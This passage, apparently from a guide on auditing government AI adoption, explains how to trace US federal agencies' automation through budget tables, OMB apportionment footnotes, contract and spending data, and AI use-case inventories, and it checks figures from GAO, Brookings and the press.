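The Energy Department's budget justification for fiscal 2026 listed $487.9 million for geothermal energy in a column headed "FY 2025 Enacted", but Congress had provided $118 million. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked GAO in July 2025 whether the department was breaking the law. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), compares the department's table with the one that accompanied the law.

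Unlike most committee tables, this one was binding, because the 2024 appropriations act required the department to spend according to it and the 2025 law kept that requirement. GAO's *Department of Energy—Application of the Purpose Statute and Antideficiency Act* (2026), a legal decision issued on June 4, concludes that the department should have listed the sums in the table. The mismatches affected six accounts.

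GAO did not find that the department had broken the law. An agency breaks the law only when it commits or spends the money, not when it puts a wrong figure in a justification. Data from GAO's other work suggested that the department had committed more than the limits allowed in five of the six accounts, but it may have drawn on leftover money from earlier years. Neither the department nor OMB had answered GAO's request for an explanation by the time of the decision. Kaptur's office (2026) points to a funding notice from February that offered $146.5 million of 2025 money for geothermal projects, well above the $118 million limit.

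The records were partly successful as a check. Two legislators found a discrepancy by comparing two public tables while fiscal 2025 was still under way. It took more than ten months to establish what the discrepancy meant, and whether there was a violation is still unresolved. The same comparison works for any agency whose budget justification has an "enacted" column, whether a person or an AI system filled it in.

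More than a decade ago, Congress told the same department to publish a five-year spending plan every year. E&E News' *DOE ignores directive from Congress to report five-year spending plans* describes a GAO finding that the department had done so only occasionally, for some programs, and that its fiscal 2026 budget contained no part of the plan. Without the plan, an outsider cannot tell whether a sudden shift toward software had been planned in advance.

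### The fight over publishing apportionments

Outsiders rarely saw apportionments until 2022. In 2019 OMB used apportionment footnotes to hold back about $214 million of military aid to Ukraine, which GAO later found illegal. *Brief for Appellees* (2026), filed by CREW and Protect Democracy, two watchdog groups that sued OMB, notes that GAO's finding followed a whistleblower's complaint. Congress responded to the Ukraine affair by ordering OMB to post each apportionment online within two business days, with its footnotes and the reasons for them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect fewer whistleblower complaints as software replaces officials, which would make this routine publication more valuable.

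OMB took the site down on March 24, 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, told Congress that apportionments contain "sensitive, predecisional, and deliberative information" and that automatic publication could endanger national security and foreign policy. OMB (2025) said in a court filing that publication had made its exchanges with agencies less candid and weakened its supervision of their spending. The Justice Department (2025) told the House speaker that it would not defend the publication law, which it considered unconstitutional. It argued that two days is too short to check for privileged material, whereas FOIA gives agencies at least 20 business days to answer a request.

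GAO replied that an apportionment legally binds the agency, so it cannot be just a step toward a decision. Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed in July 2025 and ordered OMB to restore the site. The appeals court declined to suspend the order, and the site returned on August 15 after nearly five months offline. The administration's worry about candor is reasonable for advice and drafts, but the law does not require OMB to publish those. OMB can still guide agencies in private, as the two groups point out, and has to publish only what it makes binding.

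Agencies have long sent OMB spending plans, which break an apportionment down further. The restored files showed that in 2025 OMB began writing footnotes that allowed an agency to spend only in line with a plan OMB had approved. OMB kept the plans secret. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) cites a count by CREW, one of the two groups, of at least 131 such footnotes among 2,245 apportionments, or 5.8%, between March 24 and September 5, 2025. In the previous three and a half years the share was under 0.25%. OMB did not dispute the figures.

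One footnote required the Department of Health and Human Services to submit a plan that listed its spending by category, including salaries, and each grant it expected to make, and that explained how the plan "aligns with Administration priorities". Until OMB agreed to a plan, the department could pay only salaries and bills that the law required.

OMB told the court that the plans only informed its decisions, that they contained sensitive material, and that the previous administration had not published spending plans either. Sullivan ruled on January 28, 2026 that a plan becomes part of the apportionment when the money depends on it, and ordered OMB to publish such plans, including those approved since March 2025. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, objects in *Trump Administration Abused Spending Safeguards to Advance Its Agenda* that outsiders still cannot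 tell what OMB demanded before it approved a plan.

A published spending plan may be the best forward-looking record for tracking automation, because it can separate salaries from other spending within a program. These plans may not stay public. OMB's appeal was still undecided in August 2026, according to *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. Anyone who relies on these files should save copies.

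### Automated flags for odd apportionments

OMB issues thousands of apportionments a year, too many for a reporter to read. Protect Democracy, the other group in the lawsuit, runs OpenOMB, which makes them searchable. Protect Democracy's *Flagging anomalous apportionments* (2026) describes software that marks six features:

- **Spending plan:** a binding footnote makes the money depend on a plan that the agency must submit or follow.
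- **Executive order:** a binding footnote refers to one.
- **Unallocated funds:** OMB has put money on a line that the agency cannot spend from.
- **Future years:** OMB has reserved an unusually large share for later.
- **Last quarter:** more than 30% of the money released by quarter arrives in the final three months, when an even split would be 25%.
- **Freeze:** a binding footnote allows only pay, basic running costs or payments that the law requires.

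The group warns that the software can be wrong, especially when OMB words a footnote in a new way, and that a flag does not prove a violation. Holding money for a later year can be ordinary good management.

Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counts 182 apportionments in fiscal 2026 with spending plans, 219 that used binding footnotes to enforce executive orders, and 167 that withheld money on unallocated lines. Two of the 182 were for SSA's administrative account. These are counts of documents, and OMB can revise the same account's apportionment many times a year. The scorecard also counts 164 appropriations that OMB apportioned late, including $202 million for international peacekeeping that it released on September 11, 19 days before the money expired.

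The scorecard that calls these practices abuses comes from a party to the lawsuit. The Justice Department describes apportionment as a tool for protecting public money and keeping spending in line with the law and the president's priorities. The courts have not settled the dispute, though one judge struck down an executive-order footnote in 2026. A reader judging drift can use such a footnote to see which presidential direction the agency had to follow, then check that direction against the purpose for which Congress voted the money.

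None of the six flags checks for automation. The freeze flag comes closest, since an agency that may pay only its staff and running costs cannot sign a new software contract. A reader interested in AI would have to search the footnotes and project lines for words such as "modernization", "cloud" or "artificial intelligence". That search could still miss a lot, because an agency can automate a great deal under a line called "operations".

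### A reading checklist

1. Collect three years of justifications and Appendix tables for the account. Line up the request, the estimate and the actual result for the same fiscal year.
2. Check every "enacted" figure against the law and the committee table.
3. Compare pay and full-time equivalents with spending on contracts, software and equipment. Falling pay and rising contracts under a flat total are the usual signature of automation.
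4. Compare staff with workload. If staff fall by a fifth while the agency decides more claims, ask who or what is deciding them.
5. Compare each program's actual spending with the committee table. Where the difference exceeds the notice threshold, ask committee staff for the notice.
6. Read the binding footnotes in each apportionment, along with any spending plan they mention. Compare them with the previous year's and look for lines that have disappeared.
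7. Ask the agency to explain the largest unexplained change, and keep the answer for comparison with the next justification.

A clean result on all seven would still leave a lot unseen, because budgets mostly record what an agency buys and seldom how it makes decisions. If a benefits system starts misreading the rule on seasonal workers' earnings, the error involves no purchase, so it appears on no budget line. A supplier can also add AI to software the agency already pays for, or replace the model behind it, without any new spending. Cheap AI is hard to see too. If $2 million of software replaces $30 million of staff, the technology table barely changes and the fall in pay looks like an ordinary staff cut.

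Benefit payments are a partial exception, since their accounts record what the agency paid the public. If the system wrongly refuses those workers, total payments should fall relative to the number of applicants. A better job market or a change in the law could have the same effect. An unexplained fall is therefore a reason to ask for case files and appeal results, which can show why the agency refused people.

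## Tracing AI purchases in contract and spending data

Budget papers can show that an agency is spending less on staff and more on technology. Contract records show what it bought, from whom and for how much. In the United States, anyone can search them on USAspending.gov, the government's official spending site. A contract for AI to handle claims should appear there, but many AI purchases are hard to recognize on the site and some are never listed.

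### From a signed contract to a public website

A 2006 law required a free website listing federal contracts, grants and loans. Jeff Arkin, a GAO director, told a Senate committee in *Federal Information Transparency* (2026) that the site opened in December 2007 and at first covered only obligations, the sums agencies had legally committed to pay. The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014, or DATA Act, added actual payments, linked awards to the programs that fund them, and required inspectors general to audit the data.

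GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022) describes the systems that a contract passes through on its way to the site:

1. A contracting officer, an official with authority to commit the agency's money, signs the contract.
2. The contracting office enters it in the Federal Procurement Data System, a database that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The usual deadline is three business days. The entry names the vendor and gives dates, amounts and a short description.
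3. The agency's finance office separately sends the Treasury the balance of each account, the broad categories of spending, and the obligation for each award.
4. A Treasury system called the broker pulls in the procurement entries and checks the files for errors and mismatches.
5. The Treasury publishes the result on USAspending.gov.

Each contract has an identification number that should be the same in the finance and procurement files. When the numbers match, a reader can start from an account, such as the one that pays SSA's running costs, and find the contracts it funded. In the 2021 audits, 37 of 56 inspectors general found problems with these matches.

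### How auditors test the data

Inspectors general usually drew a sample of records and tested every field for completeness, timeliness and accuracy. A field was incomplete if it was required and the agency left it out, late if it arrived after the deadline, and inaccurate if it disagreed with the contract file or the agency's own source system. A missing field also counted as inaccurate.

If a contract record has 40 required fields, of which two are blank and three others disagree with the signed contract, its completeness error rate is 5% (2 of 40). Its accuracy error rate is 12.5% (5 of 40), because blank fields also count as inaccurate. If the record was submitted a week late, its timeliness error rate is 100%. An agency's rate on each measure is the average across the sampled records. Auditors checked 17,203 fields in 385 Labor Department transactions and found 5,368 errors, according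 to the department's inspector general (DOL OIG). The accuracy error rate was 20.9%.

The table shows the rates for eight agencies in the last round of audits, in 2021.

| Agency | Completeness errors | Timeliness errors | Accuracy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Health and Human Services | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Veterans Affairs | 2.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
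| Defense | 0.7% | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| State | 7.4% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| Homeland Security | 0.5% | 19.0% | 14.1% |
| Labor | 5.3% | 4.8% | 20.9% |
| Agriculture | 74.6% | 83.4% | 77.6% |

Of 57 inspectors general, 45 rated their agency's data "excellent" or "higher" quality, the top two of four grades. Agriculture had also done badly in 2019, with error rates of 61% for completeness, 81% for timeliness and 65% for accuracy. GAO warns against comparing the rounds directly because the methods changed, so these figures don't prove that Agriculture got worse, but its problems clearly persisted. Paula Rascona, a GAO director, told Federal News Network that many errors across government occurred because systems could not supply the required fields and staff had to fill them in by hand.

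Some fields are more accurate than others. Only four inspectors general found accuracy error rates above 15% for the obligation, the sum already committed. Fourteen found them for the start date, 15 for the potential total value (the most a contract could ever be worth) and 19 for the name of the vendor's parent company. The obligation is therefore the most reliable of these fields for tracing AI purchases, and start dates are worth checking against another document.

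These tests examine existing records, so they reveal little about contracts that never reached the site. GAO put the spending missing for fiscal 2021 at $131.8 billion out of $10.1 trillion, or about 1.3%, in *Federal Spending Data Quality* (2022). The tests also check whether a description matches the contract file, but not whether an outsider would understand it. "IT support services" passes as accurate if the file has the same words, even if the service is a system that decides claims.

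### The checks since 2021

The DATA Act required only three rounds of audits. In March 2022 GAO asked Congress to consider extending them. Agencies now mostly check themselves, each certifying the quality of its procurement data to OMB once a year.

GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) found that only 36 of 70 agencies confirmed completing that report for fiscal 2023. The other 34 accounted for just 0.26% of contract obligations, so the missing reports matter less than their number suggests. The larger agencies are a bigger concern because none of the 24 largest met every OMB requirement, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also reported. Nineteen filed late, and two did not certify that staff had entered data on time. Missing a deadline does not make the data wrong, but GAO also examined how five agencies check their entries and found that one lacked a statistically valid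 sample and three did too little about the errors they found.

Several agencies have since fixed some problems. Health and Human Services now requires extra training when a field's accuracy falls to 95% or lower, but OMB had acted on none of GAO's five recommendations to it by August 2026. GSA expects to retire the procurement database in fiscal 2029, so anyone tracking an agency's purchases over several years should download the old records before then.

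Some AI purchases are missing from USAspending.gov because agencies made them through "other transaction" agreements, binding deals that are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules and that agencies like to use for new technology. Arkin found that between fiscal 2021 and 2025 the Defense Department reported $77.5 billion of these agreements to SAM.gov, another federal award site, but not to USAspending.gov. The Treasury believes the law does not require agencies to report them to USAspending.gov, while OMB advises agencies to report them according to the kind of funding they most resemble. The gap matters for AI in particular because in July 2025 the Defense Department used such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to bring in four leading AI companies.

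Subcontract records are less complete. GAO estimated that about 70% of later-stage awards in two small-business research programs involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any information about them on the site. One subaward was erroneously recorded as $1 quintillion. If a consulting firm wins a contract to modernize claims processing and hires an AI company to do the work, the public record may name only the consulting firm.

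### Searching for one agency's AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined three of the AI purchases made by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Automated Decision Support helps assess veterans' benefits claims. Persyst is medical software that detects seizures. The SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine looked for signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses, but VA dropped it in January 2023, before it went into full use.

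None of the three names contains "artificial intelligence", so searching VA contract descriptions for that phrase finds them only if whoever wrote the contract entry used it. Filtering by type of purchase helps little, because most of the AI contracts GAO reviewed were for services, and a filter for software products would miss them.

Searching for AI companies by name misses purchases made through another seller. GSA has negotiated government-wide prices for several chatbots, and its purchasing page, *Buy SI*, tells agencies to contact a reseller for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The reseller then appears as the vendor. One reseller, Carahsoft, distributes many companies' products, so its name in a record reveals little about what the agency bought. When the Air Force built a chatbot for the Defense Department, it ordered expert help through a different kind of go-between, the Wright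 Brothers Institute, under an agreement outside the normal contract rules.

Agencies can also acquire AI as part of another product. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that the agency had not requested. VA got AI when it ordered a medical software package from a GSA catalog. An accurate description of either purchase could omit AI.

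GAO's auditors also identified AI purchases without relying on contract descriptions. They started with agencies' AI inventories and news reports, then asked officials which systems had contracts behind them. The 13 purchases they reviewed involved 44 contracts and agreements. An outsider can likewise start with a system's name, search for that name, the maker and any known reseller, and then open every later order and amendment under the same contract number.

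Since the fall of 2026, even searching contracts for the phrase "artificial intelligence" has become unreliable. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order dated September 29, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing contracts keep the old words, but new solicitations and purchasing documents will probably use the new ones. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so only the label has changed. An agency could buy more AI than ever in fiscal 2027 while its contracts mentioning "artificial intelligence" fell to almost nothing.

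Searching only for the new term would be just as misleading, because agencies use both. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department web page. The Energy Department announced a set of science awards under the new name, but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in them. GSA's "Buy SI" page has a table headed "Available AI Solutions and Pricing". A search that spans the change needs to include "artificial intelligence", "AI", "superintelligence", "super intelligence" and "SI" for every year in the comparison. Because "SI" can also stand for "systems integration", someone has to check the results for false matches.

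### Counting AI contracts across the government

The best-known count of federal AI contracts comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). They searched contract descriptions for the keywords "artificial intelligence" and "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, from 28 of 441 federal agencies. The Defense Department signed 1,319 of them.

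The 6% figure understates the share of agencies that use AI, because the 28 include whole departments, such as Defense and the Interior, while a list of 441 must count many smaller bodies separately. (GAO counted 152 agencies in the government's consolidated financial statements for 2022.) Agencies also use far more AI than the number of contracts would indicate. Leaving out Defense, which does not have to publish an inventory, agencies signed 424 contracts and listed 3,611 active or planned uses in their 2025 inventories, or more than eight uses per contract. One contract can support several uses, agencies build some tools themselves, and some uses rely on older contracts, but the hidden purchases that a VA search would miss must also account for part of the gap.

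Counting contracts can also overstate how much AI agencies use. SoKat never went into full use, and by February 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency had retired two AI tools in GAO's sample, one for assessing disaster damage and one for planning.

The study's growth rates need checking before anyone quotes them. The table recalculates them from its own dollar figures.

| What grew | From | To | Published rise | Recalculated rise |
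|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, all agencies, 2024 to 2026 | $675 million | $7.2 billion | 966% | 967% |
| Potential value, all agencies, 2024 to 2026 | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion | 1,912% | 1,896% |
| Potential value, Defense, 2022 to 2024 | $269 million | $4.3 billion | 1,568% | 1,499% |
| Potential value, Defense, 2024 to 2026 | $4.3 billion | $90.7 billion | 1,605% | 2,009% |
| Potential value, Health and Human Services, 2024 to 2026 | $27 million | $138 million | 448% | 411% |

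Rounding explains the small differences in the figures for all agencies, but not the other discrepancies. Defense's share of the total rose from 95% to 98.9%, so its contracts must have grown faster than the total, yet the reported rise is 1,605% for Defense and 1,912% for all agencies. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, repeats the 966% rise in obligations but gives the starting point as $355 million, which was the potential value in 2022. Starting from $355 million, the rise would be over 1,900%.

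The contract counts have a similar problem. The follow-up reports 472 contracts in 2022, 961 in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026, but the 961 combines the first two batches, while the 1,743 covers new contracts only. Counting only new contracts gives 472, 489 and 1,743. These batches cover periods of very different length, about 20 months for the second and 30 for the third, so the pace rose from roughly 24 contracts a month to 58, about two and a half times the earlier rate.

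The $91.8 billion is a ceiling. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion of it, or 8%, and may never spend the rest. The total also depends on the potential-value field, which was among the fields inspectors general most often found wrong in 2021. The direction of the trend is believable, but the total is almost entirely from Defense, so it is little help in judging how far a civilian agency has automated.

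### One-dollar deals and payment by use

For about a year, spending records did not show how much some agencies used the leading chatbots. In August 2025 GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under OneGov, a program that negotiates prices for the whole government. Agencies paid between $0.47 and $1 each. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes a GSA official who said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. At a dollar each, 120 orders come to $120. GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion, which gives some idea of how much value the spending data left out.

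An agency paid a dollar for access whether its staff ignored the chatbot or used it to draft every refusal letter, so the price didn't show how much they used it. Ordinary licenses have a milder form of this problem, because a per-user fee reflects how many people may use a tool, not how much work it does.

Some of the new deals charge by use. GSA announced in September 2026 that agencies would get ChatGPT at half price from October 1, with no platform fee or minimum order, paying per token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes). Claude is now on similar terms at a 40% discount. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity still cost less than 50 cents per agency until February or March 2027, so spending on those three does not yet show how much agencies use them.

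When an agency pays for AI by use, its spending could give a rough measure of how much of its work is automated. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a month. If its AI processes 100,000 tokens per claim at $5 per million tokens, each claim costs 50 cents, and using AI on every claim costs $50,000 a month. A monthly bill of $5,000 would suggest that AI works on about a tenth of the claims. If the bill then rises to $50,000 while the number of claims stays flat, AI may have spread to the whole caseload. But the agency may instead have switched to a model that costs ten times as much, or started feeding in longer files for the same tenth of claims. Token counts would show whether the agency had switched to a more expensive model, but not whether it was using longer files or handling more claims with AI, so an outsider should ask for the usage reports as well as the invoices.

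Spending records can track an agency's AI use only if they tie purchases to the right agency. Agencies can order ChatGPT directly, through a reseller or through a cloud marketplace, where the charge may appear only within a general bill for computing and storage. A department may place one order for all its bureaus, which would make it unclear whether growth in spending came from the claims office or the press office. An agency may also commit a year's money at once. Its obligations would then jump on one day, and only the later payments, which the DATA Act also covers, would follow actual use. An agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers pays for no tokens.

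Nobody has a usable series of spending figures yet, because the first full quarter of usage-based payment ends on December 31, 2026. Many agencies will probably show a steep rise over the year before, simply because they used to pay a dollar. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the cheap deals postponed the real costs and made staff dependent on the tools. The last quarter of 2026 is therefore a better baseline, and later changes are best read alongside the agency's staff numbers and caseload.

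## Checking algorithm registers and AI inventories for omissions

Contract data can show that an agency bought software, but seldom which decisions the software now affects. Algorithm registers, such as the US AI use case inventory, are public lists of the algorithms a government uses, and they are supposed to supply that information. Agencies write their own entries, so outsiders have to work out which systems are missing and which descriptions have changed without notice.

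### What agencies have to list

Congress made the US inventory a legal requirement in 2022, and OMB decides what goes in it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their 2025 inventories by December 22, 2025 and post them by January 28, 2026. Agencies had to list every use in development, in trials or in operation, whether they built or bought the AI, and any use they had dropped since the last inventory. If they were unsure whether to list a use, they were supposed to include it.

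An entry has more than 20 fields. The most useful ones for spotting drift describe what the AI is for, what it produces, when it went into operation, who supplied it, and which demographic variables it uses. For uses that are fully deployed and high-impact, agencies must answer nine more questions on matters such as testing before launch, monitoring for harm, and whether people can appeal.

Agencies can legitimately leave many AI uses out of their inventories. The rules exempt the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Defense alone had 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report on the department, *Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies may also withhold an entry on grounds that would justify refusing a FOIA request, but not to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment.

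Agencies can report 20 common office uses of AI collectively, which creates a less obvious gap. One of these uses is writing first drafts of documents, so an agency that drafts all its refusal letters with AI could disclose this in a single line, unless it decides that the letters make the use high-impact.

Each agency decides for itself which systems belong in its AI inventory. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), each component has an inventory manager who consults AI and technical officials about what to add, and a department-wide lead checks the result. DHS set up this process after GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that one of the department's two cybersecurity entries was not AI. OMB reviews the inventories agencies submit but has no routine way to notice omissions.

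Even the totals vary by source. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 submitting agencies for the 3,611 entries of 2025, and a 105% rise from 1,757 entries in 2024. Brookings found a 69% rise across 41 agencies, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. Some agencies revised their 2024 lists after first publishing them, which probably accounts for much of the difference in growth. The 2025 total also includes uses that agencies have abandoned, which make up about 9% of entries according to FedScoop. Only 1,818 entries were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

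Other countries list fewer systems, or list them under weaker rules:

- The United Kingdom publishes "algorithmic transparency records". Government policy, not a statute, has required them from central departments since 2024, for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025. The British form does ask for the model's name, version and performance, which OMB's does not.
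- The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022 without a law that made listing compulsory. A missing system there may mean only that nobody volunteered it.
- Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Separately, its rules on automated decisions require departments to publish an impact assessment, a scored questionnaire that places a system in one of four risk levels.

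A short list therefore means different things in different countries. A British department with no records may have no tools that meet the test, or it may be ignoring the policy. A US agency with no entries must post a notice that it uses no AI, which outsiders can check.

### Checking the fields

The easiest test is whether the agency filled in the form completely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) checked the fiscal 2022 inventories, in which 20 agencies reported about 1,200 uses. Only five agencies had given complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was in operation, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI.

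The rules allow many inventory fields to be blank, so a simple count of blanks can overstate omissions. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, reported that the risk fields in the January 2026 DHS inventory appeared to be more than 80% empty across all records. But only 55 of the 238 entries were high-impact, and DHS did not have to fill in those fields for the other 183 (77%). If ten of the 55 were still in development or on trial, and so also exempt, the risk fields would have been 81% blank even if DHS had filled in every required one.

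Brookings used a better denominator, counting only deployed high-impact uses across the government. More than 85% of these lacked at least some required information about safeguards. That measure is strict in a different way, since it counts an entry with one blank the same as an entry with nine. The fairest figure would be the share of required answers each agency gave. Some agencies would do poorly on any measure. The FBI, for example, disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses in January 2026 and had not completed the risk requirements for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

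An inventory can also have every required field filled in without giving useful answers. GAO found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*, that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

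These judgments mostly concern different questions. GAO checked whether the information was there, while the two critics asked whether the public could use it to assess a system's risks and effects. Timing also matters because the safeguards were not due until April 3, 2026, so an accurate "in progress" may have been enough in February but would not be in October.

Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE and border officers use to match faces and fingerprints against government records, shows how little a complete inventory entry can reveal. In January, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). In a version of the entry dated June 12, ICE answered the question about monitoring for harm with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave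 no results or error rate. It also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Yet the news site 404 Media had documented a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice, as Hendrix recounts.

Ticking "yes" to a multiple-choice question takes little effort, so an outsider who wants to rely on the answer should ask for the document that supports it, such as the impact assessment or the monitoring results.

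### Comparing the register with another list

An outsider can't tell from a complete-looking form whether the agency left a system off. To find missing systems, they need a second list compiled for a different purpose.

The clearest US example comes from lawsuit records that Mackler cites, which showed about 42 AI tools at ICE in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. The same records showed about 75 systems at CBP, 62 of them active, and CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses. The similar CBP totals don't show that the page is complete, because the lists date from different years. CBP could have kept all 62, started 20 new ones and left 20 off the page, and the totals would still roughly match. Only comparing the lists name by name would reveal such omissions.

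There are four main reasons why two lists might differ:

| Reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agency started new systems between the two dates | Look up each system's start date in the next inventory |
| The lists count different things, such as tools in one and uses in the other | Match names and descriptions, and ignore the totals |
| The rules let the agency leave the system out | Ask which exclusion it relied on |
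| The agency should have listed the system and didn't | Rule out the other three |

In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved AI uses. It had listed 50 in January. A spokesperson said the extra approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, which implies that they came after the January list.

The FBI had more than doubled its list to reach 50, so it added between 25 and 50 uses in the previous year, assuming it retired few. To match Noyes's count, it would then have had to add 89 in about seven months. That pace is possible given how quickly agencies are adopting AI, but Noyes's count may also include office tools that the FBI can report collectively, or uses that it approved in 2025 and left out.

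The next inventory should help show whether the FBI left uses off its January list, because each entry for a use in operation or on trial needs a start date. Any use that began before that list came out, and that the FBI neither listed nor had grounds to exclude, was an omission. This check will miss omitted systems that were still in development, which agencies must also list but which have no start date yet.

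When an agency's AI inventory grows, some of the growth may come from uses it had previously omitted. The DHS list rose from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones in 2024, according to Just Security, a rise of 136%. But DHS (2024) explained that it had re-examined sensitive uses it had previously withheld and could now disclose something about every use the rules covered. The department's inspector general later found 66 uses that DHS had kept off the public list without formal justification. If all 66 had belonged on the 2023 list, it would have had 133 entries, and the rise to 158 would have been only 19%. The 66 may not all date from 2023, so the real growth was probably between 19% and 136%.

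Thirteen DHS uses of AI were recorded at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

#### What auditors found at the IRS

GAO made a similar comparison using the IRS's internal inventory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the inventory listed 126 active AI uses as of June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. The IRS considered 65 of them too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could see at most 61, or 48%, even if the IRS followed every rule.

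More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. GAO also found that even the internal list left out several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. It recommended that the IRS find all its existing contracts involving AI and remind the people who manage them about the reporting rules. The IRS agreed to this and to GAO's seven other recommendations.

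The missing tools suggest that agencies may omit AI systems without meaning to hide them. Staff who manage a contract may not think of it as AI, or may assume that law enforcement tools are exempt. Whatever the reason, the inventories don't show outsiders some of the uses with the gravest consequences for the people involved.

#### No inventory at all

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates from a 2020 executive order. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on AI in small business programs, reports that SBA officials could not explain why the agency had not published earlier inventories, citing missing documents and staff turnover. SBA had used AI in those years, then paused almost all of it in March 2025.

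In September 2026, SBA's inspector general reported that the agency's first inventory had omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) traces the agency's work with Palantir to a $300,000 deal in January, which contracting documents called "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Agencies must list AI they are still acquiring, and SBA posted its list two months after it signed the deal, which weakens any argument that a project begun in January did not belong in an inventory for 2025.

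The contract's name contains neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence", so a keyword search like the one described in the previous section could have missed it. A reader who checked every new SBA contract with a known AI supplier against the inventory would have found it by the spring.

### Checking the high-impact label

An agency can also list a system but avoid most of the scrutiny by deciding that it is not high-impact. OMB presumes that some categories are high-impact, including many uses in law enforcement and many that identify people by their faces or fingerprints. An agency can overcome the presumption by finding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. As of January 2026, DHS had done so for 49 uses and had labeled 55 high-impact.

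One of the 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that pulls addresses from records such as warrants to produce leads for ICE. DHS reasons that the tool only supplies addresses, which officers check before deciding what to do. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy. Hendrix notes that ELITE also helps ICE choose which neighborhoods to raid, which is hard to describe as having no significant effect.

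DHS has a point that a tool for finding addresses differs from one that orders an arrest. But an officer who reviews only the leads that software produced cannot correct for the ones it should never have suggested. DHS's reasoning could also apply to nearly everything an automated agency does. If AI drafts every refusal and a person approves each one in 20 seconds, the agency can argue that the decision is based on the person's judgment.

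The label's definition has also changed. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, while the current rules cover AI that serves as a principal basis for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with the old label, 175 kept the equivalent new one and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. More than half of the 32 lost it on the argument that the AI was not a principal basis for the outcome, and eight other uses gained the label.

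A 2023 California law ordered an inventory of every high-risk automated system that makes or helps make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. State agencies, which classified their own systems, reported none. Yet the news site CalMatters pointed out that California's prison system scores inmates on how likely they are to reoffend, and that the state's unemployment office had used software to score claims for fraud. When a whole government reports no such systems, the best response is to pick one well-known system and ask why it doesn't meet the definition.

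SBA's managers likewise told the inspector general that their fraud pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed.

### Comparing versions

Agencies can edit their inventories at any time, and OMB encourages them to. The page therefore shows the latest position and may not show what the agency has changed. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the version that DHS posted in July 2026 with the one from January:

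| System | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
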